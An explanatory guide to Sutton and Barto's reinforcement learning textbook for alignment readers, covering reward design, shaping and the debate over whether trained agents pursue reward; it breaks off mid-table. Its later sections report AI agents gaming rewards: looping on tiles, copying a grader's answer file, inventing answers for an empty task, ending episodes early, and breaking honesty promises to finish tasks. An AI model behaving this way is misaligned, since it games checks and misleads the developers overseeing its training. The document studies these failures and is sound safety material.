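# Reading Sutton and Barto's "Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction" for AI Alignment

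## What the book teaches, why alignment reading lists include it, and which chapters to read

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take by receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the correct actions. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, is the standard textbook on the subject. MIT Press published the first edition in 1998, and the second, about twice as long, came out in 2018. Sutton and Barto began the work behind the book in 1979 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Barto was a postdoctoral researcher and later supervised Sutton's doctorate.

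After an introductory chapter, the second edition has three parts. Part I (Chapters 2 to 8) covers problems small enough for a table with one entry per situation. Part II (Chapters 9 to 13) covers problems too large for a table, which require a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Part III (Chapters 14 to 17) covers psychology, neuroscience, applications and open problems, and ends with Section 17.6, four pages on the dangers and benefits of machines that learn by reinforcement.

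### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway with enough battery for three more steps. It can clean the hallway now, or use two steps to drive to the kitchen and the third to clean up the crumbs under the table.

The *agent* is the learner that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and picks an action. One step later it receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the designer sets the reward to the grams of dirt collected: 2 for the hallway, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for driving.

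Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a cleaning robot's wheels, battery and dirt sensor are all outside the agent. So is the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot and the agent knows exactly how it works. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a stipulation about a mathematical problem, and it matters for alignment because a real robot may well be able to tamper with its own dirt sensor.

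The agent's objective is a high *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ...

The *discount rate* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Cleaning the hallway brings rewards of 2, 0 and 0, so its return is 2 at any discount rate. Cleaning the kitchen brings 0, 0 and 5. With γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, so the kitchen is the better choice. With γ = 0.5 its return is only 1.25, so the robot does better to stay in the hallway. The designer can therefore change the best behavior by changing γ, even if the rewards stay the same. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher writing as TurnTrout, suggests reading γ as the probability that the agent survives each step, so that γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance at each step that the rewards end.

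A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and it may involve chance. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action taken in it, under a given policy. If the robot's policy is to head for the kitchen and γ is 0.9, the hallway has a value of 4.05, the halfway point 4.5 and the spot beside the crumbs 5. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state, a relationship called the Bellman equation. Most of the book's algorithms solve or approximate this equation.

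### Two ways to learn

Value-based methods learn a value function and derive the policy from it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. The central technique is temporal-difference learning, the subject of Chapter 6. After each step, the agent shifts its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached.

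If all the robot's estimates start at zero, its first trip to the kitchen changes only the estimate for the spot beside the crumbs. On the second trip some of that value reaches the halfway point, and on the third it reaches the hallway. The robot can learn in the middle of a trip because it uses one estimate to update another.

A *policy gradient method* adjusts the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (in a neural network, the connection weights). The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, waits until the end of an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and then makes this change for each action taken:

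θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(A|S, θ)

Here π(A|S, θ) is the probability of taking action A in state S, and α is a small step size. The last term, a gradient, points in the direction that most increases the probability of repeating the action. The update therefore makes the action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. (With discounting, the book's boxed algorithm also multiplies the update by γ to the power t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. For a choice made at the first step, as here, t is 0 and the extra factor is 1.)

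Say the robot starts with a 50% chance of each choice. Let θ be a single number, starting at zero, that a logistic function turns into the probability of choosing the kitchen, and let α be 0.1. A kitchen trip, with its return of 4.05, raises that probability to about 55%. A hallway session has a return of 2, which is also positive, so it reinforces the hallway and instead lowers the probability of choosing the kitchen to about 47.5%. Over many episodes the robot comes to favor the kitchen, but the probability rises and falls along the way.

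The remedy in Section 13.4 is to subtract a *baseline* from the return, typically an estimate of the state's value. With a baseline of 3.025, the average of the two returns, the kitchen scores +1.025 and the hallway −1.025, so either experience pushes the robot towards the kitchen. The average push is unchanged, but the updates no longer zigzag.

This method uses the reward only as a multiplier on the update. The trained policy need not contain the reward at all, which matters for the dispute over whether such agents end up pursuing reward.

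### Who recommends the book, and for what

The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley gave the book's 1998 edition the highest of five priority ratings in its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*. The entry is under "Introduction to AI/ML", next to courses and textbooks on deep learning, although the bibliography has separate categories for reward engineering and for corrigibility (designing systems that do not resist correction). The entry describes the book purely as a course in algorithms.

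That recommendation cannot be based on Section 17.6, because the discussion of societal impact is new in the second edition. However, the compilers may have seen a draft of that edition, since they list policy gradients among the book's topics, and Sutton and Barto count those among its additions too. Even so, the compilers mention only technical content.

Turner read a nearly complete draft of the second edition in 2018, while working through a reading list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. He called the book "definitely a positive experience", but found most of the exercises either too easy or too much programming work to set up. He was glad that the last chapter took alignment seriously, though its reassurances about safety did not convince him.

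Among training programs, ARENA, which teaches deep learning for technical AI safety work, makes the clearest use of the book. Its exercises include using the book's methods to build an agent for the multi-armed bandit problem (choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown). David Quarel's RL talks at ARENA's June 2023 workshop in London introduced topics in the same order as Chapters 2 to 6. As Quarel (2023) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the talks began with bandits, then covered Markov decision processes (the formal name for the kind of problem described above) and two value-based algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, before moving on to deep RL.

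A handout from those talks, Quarel's *Reinforcement Learning Basics*, includes the "reward hypothesis" from Section 3.2 of the book, the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Quarel takes this to mean that reward alone can communicate any possible goal. The claim is only a hypothesis, and Sutton and Barto themselves set an exercise asking for goal-directed tasks that their framework might fail to represent.

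Other courses rely on the book less visibly or have a different purpose. *Unit 3* of the ARENA course from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, consists of an introduction to RL, Q-learning with deep networks, proximal policy optimization, and RL from human feedback. Sutton and Barto's table of contents includes neither of the last two topics. The unit's public page lists no textbook, and only account holders can open the readings. Richard Ngo wrote in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that his older course for newcomers did not aim to teach practical programming or machine learning skills.

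The book is well established in ordinary computer science teaching. The University of Alberta required it for an RL course in winter 2026. The University of Waterloo listed it as optional reading in winter 2025, with Chapters 1 and 3 and then selected sections of Chapters 4 to 6 for the opening weeks.

### Is it out of date?

A reader who works through the book from the front will spend most of the time on value-based methods, many of them for problems small enough to fit in a table. Policy gradient methods, which account for much of the RL that developers use on language models, get one chapter of eighteen pages. Deep RL appears mainly in a section on neural networks and in case studies of Atari games and Go. Sutton and Barto say they did not try to be comprehensive and kept to core algorithms that learn online, meaning while the agent acts.

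The older algorithms are still worth reading about because they show how differently two agents can behave under the same reward. The best example is Sarsa and Q-learning, which both estimate the value of actions. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it.

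Suppose that three times out of five, the vacuum's owner overrides it beside the crumbs and sends it back. If the forced retreat counts as the robot's action, Sarsa learns that a kitchen trip yields 5 only two times in five, so it values the trip at 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. That is less than the hallway's 2, so the robot learns to avoid the place where its owner interrupts it. Q-learning still values the trip at 4.05, because cleaning remains the best action at that spot. Whether an agent learns to avoid human intervention can thus depend on a detail of the update rule, even when the reward is the same. Few newer introductions to deep RL would lead a reader to look for this.

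More importantly, the book doesn't cover RL from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and a second model, trained on those comparisons, supplies the reward. It also doesn't cover policy gradient training at the scale of today's language models.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a free overview of about 200 pages last revised in December 2025, is a good current supplement. Its Chapter 6 covers language models, with sections on human feedback, rewards that a program can verify, and the main training algorithms. One of these algorithms, GRPO, scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so readers who understand the baseline in Section 13.4 of Sutton and Barto already know much of the idea.

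### A reading route

For broader courses, Sutton and Barto suggest Chapter 1, Chapter 2 through Section 2.4, Chapter 3, and a selection of the remaining chapters. They consider Chapter 6 the most important for the subject. The route below follows theirs and adds what an alignment reader needs, for a total of about eighty pages.

1. **Sections 1.1 to 1.6.** These give the vocabulary in plain words, with a worked example on tic-tac-toe.
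2. **Chapter 2, to the end of Section 2.4.** With only one state to think about, the tension between exploring and exploiting is easy to see. Section 2.8 is an optional warm-up for policy gradients.
3. **Chapter 3.** The formal definitions are here. Section 3.2 deserves a slow reading, since it contains the reward hypothesis and the first advice on what to reward.
4. **Sections 6.1 to 6.5.** These explain temporal-difference learning, Sarsa and Q-learning. A reader who finds the start hard should go back to Section 5.1, on learning from complete returns.
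5. **Page 199, then Sections 13.1 to 13.5.** This is the part closest to how developers train language models. The page from Chapter 9 defines how often a policy visits each state, which the central theorem of Chapter 13 uses.
6. **Section 17.4.** Its subject is the design of reward signals, and it makes more sense after the algorithms that act on them.
7. **Section 17.6.** By this point the reader can judge its arguments against the methods they concern.

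Readers short of time can skip the proofs in shaded boxes and every section or chapter marked with an asterisk, including all of Chapter 11. They can also leave Chapters 14 and 15, on psychology and neuroscience, for later, along with Chapter 8 unless they are interested in agents that plan.

Whether to read Chapter 12, on eligibility traces (a way of spreading credit back over recently visited states), is less clear. Turner was advised to skip it, but its first half became his favorite part of the book. In his *Reading list for Rich's RL approach to AI* (2023), Sutton names TD(λ), the chapter's central algorithm, as the one everybody must understand completely. But he wrote the list for people who want to build agents that keep learning throughout their lives. A reader whose main concern is language models can skip the chapter on a first read. Sutton also notes in the list that the free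 online version of the textbook is slightly more up to date than the printed one.

### A map of Section 17.6

In Sutton and Barto's complete draft of January 2018 the section had the title "Reinforcement Learning and the Future of Artificial Intelligence". The published edition shortens this to "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", so older references may not match. It runs from page 475 to page 478:

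- **Page 475:** the state of AI in 2018, and what RL can offer psychology, neuroscience and human decision making.
- **Page 476, first half:** warnings about AI, and Herbert Simon's appeal to act as designers of the future.
- **Page 476, second half:** learning in simulation compared with learning in the real world.
- **Page 477:** rewards that lead to unintended behavior, and ways to reduce the risks of optimization.
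- **Pages 477 to 478:** harm during learning, lessons from control engineering, job losses and the duties of developers.

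## How to design a reward, and how it goes wrong

### Reward the outcome, not the method

Sutton and Barto's basic rule, given in Section 3.2, is to reward what you want the agent to achieve, not how you want it to get there. In their chess example, the agent should receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end of the game. If the designer also rewards it for taking pieces or controlling the center of the board, it may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

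Designers often know something about how to play well. A footnote suggests building that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value function. Experience can then correct it if it is wrong, whereas a mistake in the reward becomes part of the task.

A reward for the outcome alone can still omit something the designer wants, such as speed. In Exercise 3.7, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favor speed. The usual fix is to give a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

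### When rewards are too rare

Designers usually find a reward by trial and error, as Section 17.4 explains. They train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the reward if it learns nothing, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. They judge the agent by their own sense of what they want, which is also what they are trying to express in the reward, so this method catches only the failures they can see.

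Sometimes an agent earns rewards so rarely that it has nothing to learn from. A chess program that starts with random moves loses every game against a strong opponent, and identical losses don't show which moves were better. Section 17.4 discusses five remedies.

An agent rewarded for reaching subgoals may never reach the real goal. Rewarding subgoals is still the most tempting approach, because it takes little effort and gives the agent something to learn from right away.

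Suppose an agent stands at a door. It can finish the task, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or step back, which earns nothing. If it steps back, it can come through the door again, and the designer has added a bonus of 1 for that, to encourage progress. Finishing is worth 10. Stepping back and coming through forever is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ... = γ/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the return from never finishing is 4.7, so the agent does best to finish. With γ = 0.99, that return is 49.7, so the best policy is never to finish. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.951. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more farsighted can therefore break a reward that used to work.

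Something similar happened in an early experiment with a bicycle-riding agent. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen (2016) uses the experiment as a warning in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### A bonus that leaves the goal unchanged

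In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward at every step:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses the same amount on the way down, so it gains nothing overall by going around in a loop.

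At the door, let Φ be 1 at the door itself and 0 everywhere else, and let the new bonus replace the old one. Stepping back now costs 1, coming through earns γ, and finishing earns 10 − 1 = 9. The value of looping forever is

−1 + γ² − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁴ + ... = −1

Finishing therefore beats looping by 10 at every γ below 1, just as it would without the bonus. The same cancellation happens for any policy and any choice of Φ. Klassen explains that the bonus shifts every policy's value in a state by −Φ(state), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

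Another of the book's remedies is to leave the reward alone and start the agent with a guess at the value function. This is equivalent to adding the potential-based bonus (see the book's notes on Section 17.4). Wiewiora (2003) proved the equivalence for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent that receives the bonus and starts with all its estimates at zero gets −1 the first time it steps back from the door, so its estimate is too high by 1. An agent with no bonus whose estimates at the door start at 1 gets nothing for the same step, so its estimate is also too high by 1. Wiewiora showed that the two agents make identical updates from then on, as long as they have the same experiences. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, they also behave alike.

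The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. Wiewiora warns that a poor choice of potential can slow learning, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit depends on the agent's initial values and the task's own rewards. In the humanoid robot tests in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, the bonus sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping rewards.

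The method also helps little when developers train a language model with GRPO and one score per answer. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the end, the bonuses add up to the same total for every answer to a given prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels this total.

### Gradual training, experts and automated search

Sutton and Barto call shaping, a technique from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, particularly effective. They warn readers not to confuse it with potential-based shaping. The designer starts with a reward the agent can already earn, or with an easier version of the task, and gradually changes it into the real one. The vacuum cleaner from the first section might start beside the crumbs, then halfway to the kitchen, and only later in the hallway. The last stage uses the original task and reward, so the agent ends up training on the right goal. However, someone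 has to design the stages, and a designer who stops too early leaves the agent with an easier goal than the one intended.

If the designer can't say what the rewards should be, the agent can learn from an expert. It can copy the expert's behavior directly, or it can infer a reward from that behavior (inverse reinforcement learning) and then train on it. Either way, the agent may eventually outdo the expert.

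An expert's behavior never identifies a single reward. If every action earned the same reward, any behavior would be optimal, so that reward fits every expert. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, so infinitely many other rewards fit too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends that result to all reward changes that preserve optimal policies. This ambiguity matters for safety because two rewards that fit the expert equally well may make different actions optimal in situations the expert never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires knowing how the environment works and which features the reward depends on, and solving the whole task several times.

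Finally, a program can search for a good reward. It trains an agent on each candidate for a while and scores the results against a "high-level" objective that encodes what the designer wants. This can find rewards that a designer would miss, but every candidate requires a training run, and the designer still has to specify the true goal in the high-level objective.

### When a different goal works better

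Experiments with such searches showed that the best reward for an agent is not always the designer's own goal. According to Section 17.4, this is because agents have limited computing power, information and time to learn.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can look only one reward ahead. If the designer rewards it only for collecting dirt, it compares a reward of 2 for cleaning the hallway with 0 for driving towards the kitchen, so it stays and collects 2 grams. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for each step towards the kitchen, it drives there and collects 5 grams.

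Rewarding driving, which is only a means, seems to break the rule in Section 3.2, but that rule assumes an agent that can work out the means for itself. A reward that makes up for a weakness can also encourage the wrong behavior once the weakness is gone. With a bigger battery and more foresight, the same robot could drive back and forth to collect the driving bonus. Sutton and Barto's own example is taste. Animals can't measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes, which can be harmful in an environment unlike the one they evolved in.

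Turner's review quotes a sentence from this passage out of context. Turner treats the remark that "it may be impossible for the agent to achieve the designer's goal", whatever its reward, as an admission of how hard alignment is. In the book, the remark is about limits on computation, information and time, and it explains why giving the agent a different goal may help. It doesn't support the claim that alignment is hard, though Turner may well be right about that.

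### The warning in Section 17.6

In Section 17.6, Sutton and Barto return to rewards as a safety problem. They argue that with RL, as with every optimization method, it is hard to write an objective that produces the desired results and no undesirable ones. A reward specifies the goal only indirectly, so designers won't know how closely the agent's behavior will match what they want until it has finished learning.

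Sutton and Barto illustrate this with two stories. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood because he doesn't know enough magic to stop the broom. In "The Monkey's Paw", a talisman grants wishes literally, and a couple who wish for money receive it as compensation for their son's death. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, retold this second story in 1964.

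Sutton and Barto add that an agent's surprises are sometimes welcome, as when it solves a problem in a new way. Other times, its solution violates considerations the designer never thought of. They therefore call careful reward design essential when people can neither vet an agent's actions nor easily interrupt it.

The safeguards they list include constraints, policies that account for risk, and optimizing for several objectives at once. A constraint that let the agent through the door only once would prevent the loop. But a designer would add that constraint only after thinking of the loop, and the warning is mainly about failures nobody has thought of.

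### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Developers of language models now deal with it during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out themselves. The fix passed the tests, so the agents got the reward.

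In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this happens because developers care about many things, but a reward combines them into one score. A valid proof and a made-up argument may therefore score the same, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

Three studies from 2026 measured the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is the closest to the door example. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test environments from 2017, into text. In the environments that test for a badly specified goal, the agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures what the designer wanted.

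In one of these, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto a single arrow tile and back again. Its average hidden score was 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

Unlike the loop at the door, this loop wasn't the best way to earn reward. The Qwen model earned a visible reward of 24.1 with its laps, while GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4. The Absent Supervisor environment has a more clearly faulty reward, because it penalizes a dangerous shortcut only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and got a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

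Some of the failure occurred because the prompts never stated the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, though it still did much worse than the model that completed laps without being told.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race, with a hidden score near 0. In an environment with a penalty of −1 per step, like the book's maze, models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. This stopped the penalties by ending the episode, although reaching the goal would have given far more reward.

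*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether RL makes models more likely to cheat on new tasks. It introduces eight settings, ranging from coding to sales and customer service. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files is empty. The grader checks only the format of each answer, so a model can pass by inventing an answer instead of reporting the empty file.

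The rate of cheating rose after RL training for reasoning in all four pairs of models compared, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. We also can't tell from these figures whether such models want reward, since a model can repeat a habit from training without wanting reward.

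*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs with file and coding tools. Each job could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL straight from the base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but relied mainly on supervised training afterwards, had an exploit in 0.6% of runs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a much smaller relative increase, 56%, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1,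 another reasoning model trained with RL. Both studies found an increase, but its size varies with the model and the tasks.

### What countermeasures achieved

The largest improvement came from securing the test environment. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked each step of the work. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). These measures put into practice Sutton and Barto's stipulation that the agent can't control how its reward is calculated.

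Models also cheated more when the honest solution took more work. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the same shortcuts available, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. So if a model doesn't cheat on easy tasks, that is only weak evidence that it won't cheat on harder ones.

Instructions reduced cheating in some settings. With the empty task file, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't do, and cheating fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Similar permission to give up worked less well on coding problems. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced the overall cheating rate for all but one model, though outside a test, developers often won't know which exploit to forbid.

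Çağatan and Zhao's fixes mostly failed in the gridworlds. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history, and rewarding more varied output. None of these got the models to the safe policy in Absent Supervisor. The models had settled on the shortcut before trying the safe route, so training had no safe behavior to reinforce.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports on a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

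## Does a system trained on reward end up pursuing reward?

Sutton and Barto define RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". A reader can take three different claims from that wording:

1. Any goal can be expressed as maximizing a sum of rewards.
2. RL algorithms search for policies that earn high reward.
3. The agent that comes out of training wants reward.

Sutton and Barto propose the first claim as a hypothesis and build the book on the second. They don't argue for the third, though their wording can suggest it. In Section 1.3, for example, they call maximizing total reward the agent's "sole objective". But in the book, "agent" includes the learning algorithm as well as the policy, so the phrase describes the problem the algorithm has to solve. When a developer releases a language model, users get only the policy, and whether that policy pursues reward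 is a separate question.

### Can a reward express any goal?

The first claim is the reward hypothesis from Section 3.2. Sutton and Barto support it mainly with examples of tasks that fit.

David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the designer can compare any two outcomes. People often can't, because they care about things that share no common scale. If the owner of the robot vacuum can't say how much dirt it would have to collect to justify frightening the cat once, any reward that covers both will set a tradeoff the owner hasn't chosen.

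Another condition rules out absolute priorities. Suppose the owner would not accept any risk of injuring the cat for a cleaner floor. If the penalty for an injury is 1,000,000, the robot still earns more reward on average by collecting 5 grams of crumbs than by doing nothing whenever the risk of injury is below five in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

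### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) quotes the book's definition near the start. In a footnote, Turner names Sutton and Barto among the many people who, in his view, wrongly expect smart trained agents to pursue reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without the task being done to having the task done without getting reward. He doesn't expect RL to produce reward optimizers by default.

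The main reason is the way training changes a policy. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen behavior to do with trash. Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. That knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward. This fits REINFORCE, where the reward is only a multiplier on the update. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 as not true in general. The revised essay describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

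Turner adds that an intelligent robot would avoid the button. The robot currently cares about putting trash away, and it would foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead and to stop putting trash away.

Some RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner argues that this doesn't guarantee the robot ends up at the button, because the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it, so a huge reward in one state eventually affects choices in all the others. If people learned this way, cocaine on the other side of the world would make them travel there. Real agents don't explore every possibility, and one that tried every action would soon do something fatal.

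Others argue that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

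In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the environment. The essay leaves open two points that matter for language models. Turner grants that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since such thinking could help with all of them. Turner also had not yet analyzed RL that starts from a pretrained language model.

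### The replies

Some critics defended the textbooks by arguing that the algorithm's job is to find a policy that maximizes reward, and that researchers would replace an algorithm that did this badly. Similarly, biologists are right that evolution favors genetic fitness, even though people have other goals. This is a good defense of the book's wording, but it doesn't address Turner's claim about trained policies.

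Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, goes further and argues that reward is the target in most current AI and in most of the book's methods, starting with the bandits in Chapter 2. Branwen is largely right about the book, because a value-based agent uses predicted reward directly to choose its actions. If such an agent learned that pressing a button gave more reward than doing its task, it would press the button.

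The claim about current AI is harder to support from the choice of algorithm alone, because developers train language models largely with policy gradient methods, which Turner's essay still covers.

### A button that pays 10

Suppose an agent has two actions. Doing its task earns a reward of 1, and pressing a button that directly sets the reward earns 10. Pressing the button is *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Sutton and Barto assume in Section 3.1 that the agent can't do this. If a real system has such a button, pressing it is the action with the highest return.

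The book's softmax policy gives each action a numerical preference H and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(button) = exp H(button) / (exp H(button) + exp H(task))

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.001 of pressing the button. Its average reward is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009. The expected push on the button's preference, before multiplying by the step size, is the chance of a press times the amount by which the button beats the average:

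0.001 × (10 − 1.009) ≈ 0.009

On average, then, training favors the button, but in any single run the agent learns about the button only by pressing it. With a fixed baseline of 1, an episode spent on the task changes nothing, because the reward minus the baseline is 1 − 1 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first press raises the button's probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the fourth raises it to about 48%.

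The chance that the agent never presses the button is 90% over 100 episodes (0.999¹⁰⁰), but only about 0.005% over 10,000. Turner can cite the 100-episode case, in which the button usually goes unpressed and so has no effect on the policy, even if its reward is a million. Branwen can cite the 10,000-episode case, in which the agent almost certainly presses the button, and each press makes the next more likely.

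The long-run figure depends on the probability staying at 0.001 until the first press. Without a baseline, each completed task makes a press slightly less likely. If the agent hasn't pressed the button by episode 10,000, the probability has dropped to about 0.0003, but the chance of getting that far without a press is only about 0.4%. If an agent understood the button and avoided it, as Turner expects, its probability of pressing could be practically zero from the start. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent in the early stage, when it might press the button by accident.

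An agent this simple has no beliefs about reward. If someone disconnected the button after training, the agent would keep pressing it. A language model can have beliefs about what earns reward, so researchers can test whether it acts on them.

### What spreads along with reward

The push of 0.009 is the covariance between reward and pressing the button, a measure of how much the two vary together. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a more general rule in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. If a trait is visible in a model's answers, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. The rule has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology. It implies that a trait can spread because it accompanies rewarded answers, even if the reward doesn't depend on it, but that it can't spread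 if no answer shows it.

They tested the rule on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a suggested answer, but only the correct answer earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

This supports Turner's point that training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. But thinking about the grader (the program or model that scores answers) can spread in the same way, if it turns up more often in high-scoring answers. Working out what the grader checks can also help in almost any task, whereas a habit of following suggestions helps only when the prompt contains good ones.

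*Physics of RL* develops this idea with a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability. This fits Turner's concession about broad training, but a toy model can't be used to determine how much a particular language model seeks reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. It aims to let researchers use measurements to test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures.

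### Testing whether models follow the grader

A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a coding model that could cheat on its tests but holds back because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but only because it is seeking reward, so observing its behavior would not reveal the problem.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and forum threads. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently, each doing what the grader in its documents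 rewards.

The researchers didn't just put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested. They also needed the grader and the leaders to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned only what one authority preferred tended to assume that the others wanted the same.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

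They then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Stage of o3's training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
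|---|---|---|---|
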